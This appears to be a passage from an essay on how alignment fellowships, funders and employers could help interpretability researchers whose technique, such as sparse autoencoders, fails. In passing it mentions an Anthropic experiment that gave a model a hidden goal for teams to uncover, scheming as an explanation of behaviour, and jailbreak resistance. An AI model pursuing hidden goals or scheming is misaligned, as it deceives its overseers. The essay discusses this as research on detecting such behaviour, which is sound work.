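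If the technique fails, the fellow finishes with a dataset, a tuned probe, experience of a second technique and two people who can describe their work. In the earlier example, a finished SAE paper added 5 points to G and 10 to S, and was worth 8 points when p was 0.3. Suppose that in the new paper only 3 of the 10 specific points depend on SAEs, while 7 depend on probes, which employers have a 0.9 chance of valuing. The paper is then worth

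5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 12.2.

The numbers are invented to illustrate how the plan works as insurance. Its main drawback is the two weeks of work at the start, most of which a careful SAE paper would have needed anyway.

### Techniques that look bad at first

A four-week test can lead a researcher to abandon a good technique. Lindsey's team usually explores more freely than the DeepMind post recommends. Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe a MATS project, led by Christina Lu, that began with a vague question: what is the "Assistant" character in a language model? Lu's team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. It then found that the main direction of variation in its data seemed to represent how much the model was behaving like the Assistant, and tested whether holding the model at a high value along that direction made it harder to jailbreak. Nanda and colleagues say that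 inventing a proxy task at the start might have led nowhere. They think Lindsey's team can work with looser rules because it has excellent judgment and early access to new models, which most of their readers lack.

The history of work on neurons is a warning about early evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. With ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable. If Cammarata is right, the field gave up on neurons partly because it had studied a badly built network. That mistake came from settling on an explanation for the bad results, not from a deadline, and a stopping rule can't prevent it.

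The choice of task also affects whether a technique looks useful. In an experiment led by Samuel Marks, Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The winning team had an SAE, and according to Nanda, its New York member finished before West Coast colleagues had started work. A fellow who tested SAEs only as classifiers would have missed this use.

A stopping rule should end one fellow's project without ending research on the technique. Suppose a technique is useful, but an inexperienced fellow has only a 40% chance of showing this by week 4. A single fellow will wrongly stop 60% of the time, but if three fellows test it independently, all three will stop only about 22% of the time (0.6³). Repeated tests help only if the fellows publish what they tried and nobody treats the first failure as final. The tests also aren't independent if all three fellows use the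 same faulty code.

### Work that needs years

Some research can't produce a meaningful result in ten weeks. The DeepMind team says that work on new model architectures, for example, needs more time between check-ins. A fellow could use the first ten weeks to find out whether a problem is worth more time, and then work on it during the MATS extension. A mentor whose project won't produce anything for a year should probably give it to someone who already has papers or funding for the whole year.

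Others object to the pragmatic approach itself. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that open-ended curiosity often drives the most important discoveries, and that asking how research will be useful steers people away from them. In this view, Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical uses of their theories before they had the theories. The DeepMind team had partly conceded the point, since it wants some of the field to do curiosity-driven work but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

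Gao (2025) published a fuller defense, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, four days after the DeepMind post. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still wants to understand neural networks completely. One reason is that two explanations, such as scheming and confusion, can predict the same behavior. Gao compares studying behavior to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger. Future AI may also differ greatly from today's models, and a method is more likely to keep working if researchers know why it works.

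Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress on ambitious work. They can replace everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and check whether the model still does the task. In 2022, a well-known explanation of one simple behavior needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't exact, because the team uses new models that it trains to be easier to understand.

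A commenter replied to Gao that no human could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much detail about the world. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if it aims only for a better partial explanation, but still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, likewise finds that each approach has something important and lacks something.

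A mentor on Gao's side of this debate could still use the ten-week plan with a different test. For instance, by week 4 a circuit might have to preserve 90% of the model's performance on a task when the fellow replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. Gao notes that stricter tests are unattractive because a paper that passes one may look no more impressive than older work that passed an easier one. The mentor's reference would therefore matter even more, since a fellow who chose the stricter test will need someone to explain this to employers.

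### Following the mentor to the next technique

A fellow who changes technique because their mentor did still depends on the mentor, and the new technique can fail too. Ayonrinde's fellowship project improved the Jacobian lens, which Lindsey's team had introduced earlier in 2026. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the new version sorts activations into clusters and fits a separate lens to each, which helps mostly by showing which clusters to ignore. In their tests, it more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Ayonrinde already had a record from earlier work, but a newcomer whose first paper improved the same lens would have much less other work to rely on if the lens failed.

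Pragmatic interpretability reduces this risk because fellows practice choosing between methods, a skill that should outlast any one method. But if the mentor makes every choice, the fellow mainly learns what the mentor would choose. Before the meeting in week 4, the mentor could ask the fellow to write a page arguing for continuing or stopping, and read it before sharing an opinion.

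## What programs, funders and employers can do

Programs, funders and employers can offer a fellow whose technique failed a place in another stream, a second grant or a job, while a mentor can write a fair reference but can't offer any of these. They also influence who enters the field and whether anyone hears about a negative result.

### A smaller penalty for distant experience

In the MATS selection example described earlier, the applicant with distant experience scored 59 and an equally graded applicant with direct experience scored 75. If MATS multiplied the distant applicant's research skills grade by 0.80 instead of 0.60, the score would be

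0.50 × (80 × 0.80) + 24.5 + 10.5 = 67.

The applicant would then be 8 points behind instead of 16, and could catch up by scoring about 23 points higher on technical execution, which is hard but no longer impossible. The change would help outstanding researchers from other fields most, because at 0.60 a perfect 100 for research skills counts no more than a 60 from someone with direct experience.

Some of the new fellows would probably fit their streams less well. Averaged over three cohorts, application features explained about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings, a correlation of about 0.5. If ratings follow a bell curve, a fellow who is one standard deviation below another on those features will still get the better rating about a third of the time. MATS also found that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though it changed how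 it reviewed applications. So a modest change to the formula probably wouldn't do much harm.

But that analysis left out relevance, which mentors seem to care about. When MATS used mentors' choices to set the weights in the score, research skills adjusted for relevance rose from 50% to 57% of the total. Streams also almost never ranked applicants with the lowest scores in the final stage. A physicist who barely passes the screen under the new rule might write eight stream applications and get no offer. The smaller penalty would work best if streams that welcome outsiders said so in their descriptions.

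### Choosing a project late, or changing streams

Programs can also let fellows commit later. Besides the shared stream where Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, MATS has smaller streams that leave the topic open at first. One on agent foundations, the theory of what AI agents are and when people can trust them, aims to settle each fellow's topic by the second week. A trial week takes up about 8% of a twelve-week program, but it lets fellow and mentor learn whether they work well together. MATS thinks this has a large effect on performance because applications predict ratings poorly, but applications would also predict poorly if the ratings were unreliable.

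A fellow who finds out in week 4 that a technique doesn't work needs a way to change streams, so the program could open a transfer window then. The fellow would show a research manager how the technique compared with the baseline and find another mentor willing to take them, and the first mentor could not veto the move.

Spare places may be easier to find than they seem. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for 223 fellows, but it expected to accept only 80. Some of the mentors it chose presumably got fewer fellows than they wanted. MATS also consults experts with a range of views when it picks mentors, and *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* mentions a "research diversity metric" in mentor selection. A fellow who wants to leave one agenda should therefore have several others to choose from. Conmy already does something similar to a transfer before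 the program starts, by interviewing people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't take.

The first mentor would lose someone they had spent a month training. If transfers became common, mentors might teach less in the first weeks or prefer applicants who seemed unlikely to leave. The fellow would have only eight weeks left and would need perhaps four to learn the new technique.

### Extension places for people who change direction

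A transfer window would help much more if it came with a chance of an extension. Someone who changed direction in week 4 may have neither the endorsement nor the good review that an extension normally requires. MATS could reserve a tenth of its extension places for these fellows, which would be nine places if 90 of 120 fellows continue. The new mentor would provide the endorsement, and reviewers would judge how well the fellow tested the first technique and whether the new plan makes sense.

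The extension stipend is about $46,000 for six months, so nine additional places would cost about $415,000, excluding housing and computing. Reserving existing places would cost almost nothing but displace at most nine other fellows. The main danger is that fellows with weak projects would avoid the normal review by claiming to be changing direction. Requiring a finished comparison with a baseline would prevent most of this.

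No program has published results from such a scheme. The case for it rests on the pivot studies described earlier, which suggest that researchers do worse just after a move and may recover later. A fellow whose funding ends in week 12 has to look for work before having had much time to recover.

### Registries and registered reports

Fellows would lose less by reporting a negative result if a journal had agreed in advance to publish it. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher proposed a registry where researchers would submit their plans before running an experiment. Ideally, the registry would be linked to a journal that guaranteed publication whatever the result. Other researchers could then see what had already failed. Scher also thought automated researchers might one day read thousands of small negative results that no person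 would have time to read.

Scher then listed many drawbacks and concluded that the registry was not "a very good idea". Someone would have to check that each experiment was done competently, and the best reviewers have more important work to do. Companies would keep some work private. If the registry left out dangerous research, a novice might learn from the gaps where to look. Above all, many researchers would need to join, and they may not want to spend weeks writing for a venue their colleagues don't respect. Scher preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from senior researchers.

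A single fellowship could avoid several of these problems by making registration a condition of the stipend, keeping sensitive plans private and using the research plans that fellows already submit midway through the program.

Evidence from psychology suggests that registering a plan isn't enough. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and found no lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size needed, and they took no longer to publish.

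Registered reports go further, because a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect any data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals have since adopted it. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

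That is a large difference, but researchers chose their own format, and they may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt or for replications of findings they distrust. Still, the contrast with plain preregistration suggests that a promise to publish matters more than a public plan. The registered report format also doesn't seem to make research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigor and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

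A full journal review would take too long for a fellowship, but a program could run a smaller one. Two researchers from outside the fellow's stream would each spend two hours reviewing the planned comparison before the fellow runs it. If they approved it, the program would promise to publish the finished report under its own name and to treat a negative result the same as a positive one when awarding extensions. Reviewing plans from 120 fellows would take 480 hours. A program could start with fellows who ask for a review, since much exploratory work has no main comparison to review in week 4.

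*Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI research should adopt preregistration, but notes that AI venues don't require it and that it can make projects longer and more stressful. Preregistration is feasible in at least some safety work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras preregistered the hypotheses for a test of whether six leading models stay as safe inside scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. Across 62,808 observations, two of the three scaffolds made almost no difference, and the third lowered the safety rate by 7.3 percentage points. A mixed result like this is more convincing because the hypotheses were recorded before the test.

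### Where negative results could go in 2025 and 2026

Alignment researchers have mostly used quicker and less formal routes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team posts progress updates containing short pieces that fall below its standard for a paper. In the first update, the team reported that a training trick from Anthropic did worse than the existing method until the team modified it. The team also described failed attempts to train SAEs on artificial models and warned that some of the findings would turn out to be wrong. The second update was the 2025 post in which the team deprioritized SAE research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists that post among DeepMind's main safety outputs of the year, alongside full papers.

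Reporting results in a short update might take a fellow two days instead of several weeks. But readers take DeepMind's updates seriously because they know the team. A fellow's update would get more attention if the program regularly published its fellows' updates together, with a mentor or research manager vouching that each experiment ran properly.

Workshops offer more recognition. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) invited replications, critiques and inconclusive work to its meeting at that year's NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and said that papers hiding important limitations would be rejected. More than 600 people attended the workshop, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. In 2026, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a challenge to retest published results with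 stronger baselines. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, in its seventh edition, takes papers of up to four pages and welcomes work on "trivial baselines that work suspiciously well", which closely describes the SAE probing result.

A fellow who needs a more formal publication can now aim for the official reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* allows failures to reproduce a result, but the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept the paper first. A paper in this track is a better credential than a workshop paper, but much harder to get within a fellowship.

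The editors of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for the field, say of negative results that "we would like more of them", but the journal's scope is mainly theoretical. They want claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset, and they reject interpretability findings that come without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. A paper showing that SAEs perform worse than probes on 113 datasets would have to argue for something more general. When a commenter on *An alignment journal coming soon* asked about accepting papers before their results are known, one organizer called it "probably low priority". The organizer thought theoretical work was less vulnerable to publication bias, and added that a journal requiring preregistration would lose authors to journals that don't.

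These calls for papers show that fellows can submit negative results, but they don't show how many such papers are accepted or whether employers value them. The Alignment Journal argues that workshops don't provide the formal publications people need to advance their careers.

### Grants for retraining

After a fellowship ends, a researcher who wants to change technique needs money more than a place to publish. A funder could offer three months' pay to someone whose technique is no longer well regarded. At the MATS extension rate, this would cost about $23,000 per person, or $460,000 for 20 people. By comparison, the Alignment Journal estimates that a typical research paper in the US costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

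The grant could also pay for Scher's idea. The researcher would spend the first two weeks, costing about $3,500, writing up what didn't work, and the rest learning a new technique with an adviser. Funders should ask for evidence of careful past work and the name of someone willing to advise. They shouldn't ask for a detailed research proposal, because someone who has just left SAEs can't yet write a good one about something else.

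Nobody has tested such grants in alignment. They might attract people who would struggle with any technique, and three months may be too short. Tan switched quickly, but he was in a strong stream. AI agents may also shorten the learning period so much that some people won't need a grant.

### Do funders punish ambitious work that fails?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much grants discourage risky work. In one online discussion, a researcher argued that jobs and funding both favor less ambitious safety projects. Another agreed about jobs, because AI companies steer people towards the problems they have now, but not about funding. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, quickly thought of about $40 million in grants from the previous year for one kind of ambitious work, which uses mathematics to seek stronger guarantees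 of safety. The grantmaker didn't think this settled the question, but thought it limited how strong the bias could be.

Some participants thought certain directions had received too much encouragement. One said mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because its researchers could have done something more useful and because its ambitious mood made the research worse. Others pointed out that very few people can judge ambitious proposals well, and that newcomers learn faster from narrow projects with quick feedback.

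The $40 million is for starting ambitious work. A fellow whose technique has failed needs to know whether funders will support them again, which they can't learn from this figure. Many SAE newcomers' work may not count as ambitious, since the researcher who began the discussion considered it incremental to apply SAEs to a new problem or improve them slightly. These newcomers played a small part in someone else's large, risky project, so they shared the risk but would have received little of the credit if it had succeeded.

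If the skeptics are right, funders shouldn't reward people for having chosen a poor direction. Retraining grants mostly avoid this, because they pay people to leave that direction. Funders also bear some responsibility for where newcomers went. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, describes interviews that MATS staff held with 31 senior people in AI safety in early 2024. The funders among them wanted more proposals on a few established directions, such as MATS mentors' agendas. A newcomer who followed those preferences could easily have ended up working on SAEs.

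Funders could spread the risk by supporting several techniques for the same question. For example, they could pay three small teams to detect deception, one with SAEs, one with probes and one by reading the model's written reasoning, and compare the results on a test set none of the teams had seen. A team whose technique did worse would already know the data and the people using the other techniques. With a fixed budget, each team would get only a third of the money, which might be too little for a technique that needs expensive training.

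A funder that relies on one group of advisers may back similar ideas. *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a platform where several evaluators rank projects and funders choose whose rankings to follow. Each evaluator earns 2% of the money funders direct through their ranking. The platform could support a wider range of techniques if the evaluators disagree, but they might also learn to favor whatever funders already like.

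### Hiring for judgment

An employer can reduce the harm a failed technique does to a candidate by judging how the candidate tested it. Before an interview, someone could give the interviewer only the question, data and methods from the candidate's paper. The interviewer would judge whether the baseline was fair and what each possible result would have meant, then read the results. This would take an hour or two per finalist.

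The interviewer could also show the candidate a flawed comparison, such as an SAE classifier that uses the whole text against a probe that uses only the last word, and ask what to check next. This would work best in conversation, since a candidate with a take-home test could probably use an AI model to find the flaw.

An employer can still learn something about a candidate's judgment from how the technique fared and when the candidate chose it. Starting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) project in 2023 was reasonable, but a candidate who started a similar one in late 2025 should be able to explain why. A good interviewer would ask when the candidate first had doubts and what they did about them.

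Safety teams have published little about how they judge such candidates. In the 2024 interviews, teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced "iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from each one. yams and colleagues suggest recognizing iterators partly by output. Of two postdocs with the same time in academia, they would consider the one with substantially more papers of similar quality the better iterator. This rule is sensible for many jobs, but it would count against a fellow who spent two months on a strong baseline and published one negative paper instead of two positive ones.

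Employers should also check whether their tests predict later performance. MATS found in three cohorts that a timed coding test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. Admitted fellows had mostly done well on the test, which weakens the correlation, but MATS still plans to rely on it less. An interview about baselines could be just as uninformative.

### The danger of following fashion

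These measures could make the field worse. If leaving a technique is very easy, people may leave whenever it becomes difficult or unpopular, and never learn one well enough to find its deeper faults. Chanin's work on SAE benchmarks came after years of working with SAEs. Researchers may also have given up on neurons too early. Mentors would have less reason to teach difficult skills to someone who might leave in a month. If everyone who leaves SAEs joins the same new stream, the program will have funded a move from one fashionable technique to another.

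Researchers already follow fashion under the present system. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a fashion, and they drew in newcomers when programs did little to help anyone switch techniques. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes research clustering around a few ideas, partly because funders and researchers belong to the same small social world. It also reports complaints from academics that the many new interpretability trainees tend to "reinvent" existing methods. People can follow fashion when they choose their first technique, then stay with it because switching is hard.

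Still, the objection justifies putting conditions on transfers. A fellow should finish a fair comparison before transferring, write up the result and transfer only once. Programs should publish where transferring fellows go, so that people can see a rush towards one stream. Funders should also support a few people for several years to keep working on an unfashionable technique. Some of them will be wrong, but they will know how to revive the technique if the field gave up on it too soon.

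### Which measures to try first

The order below is a judgment that weighs cost against evidence.

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Review a fellow's main comparison before the result | Four hours of reviewing per project | Large difference in psychology, but without random assignment |
| 2. Judge baselines and reasoning in hiring | An hour or two per finalist | Indirect |
| 3. Reduce the penalty for distant experience | Somewhat worse fit; more applications to read | Indirect: applications predict ratings only loosely |
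| 4. Let fellows choose projects after arrival | About a week per fellow | Already in use, but nobody has compared outcomes |
| 5. Pay for short write-ups of negative results | About $3,500 each | Many null results never reach a manuscript; nobody has tested the grants |
| 6. Allow transfers, with reserved extension places | Mentors' time; up to $46,000 per added place | Indirect, from studies of pivots |
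| 7. Fund retraining after a fellowship | About $23,000 each | Indirect, from the same studies |
| 8. Fund several competing techniques | Less money for each | Mostly argument |
| 9. Build a registry for the whole field | Permanent staff and wide cooperation | Weak: plain preregistration didn't lower the share of positive results |

A program could test several of these measures by random assignment, and the write-up grants would be the easiest to test. Whenever a project ended with a negative result, the program would toss a coin to decide whether to offer the fellow two more weeks' pay to write it up, then check six months later whether a report had appeared. If the grant raised the share of negative results reported from 30% to 60%, the program would need about 42 negative results in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a third of projects end negatively, that would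 take a little over two cohorts of 120 fellows.

MATS could test the smaller penalty by randomly dividing the last 100 places in its final selection stage between distant applicants who pass only at 0.80 and the applicants they would displace. MATS wouldn't tell streams which rule had let each applicant through. It would compare how many people from each group made a stream's list, and later how mentors rated those who joined, though probably too few would join for the ratings to be conclusive.

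Retraining grants would be harder to study. If 40 qualified people applied for 20 grants, a lottery would be a fair way to award them. But even if the grants doubled the share with a research job a year later, from 40% to 80%, a trial of that size would miss the effect about a quarter of the time. Several funders would need to run the same lottery and combine their results.
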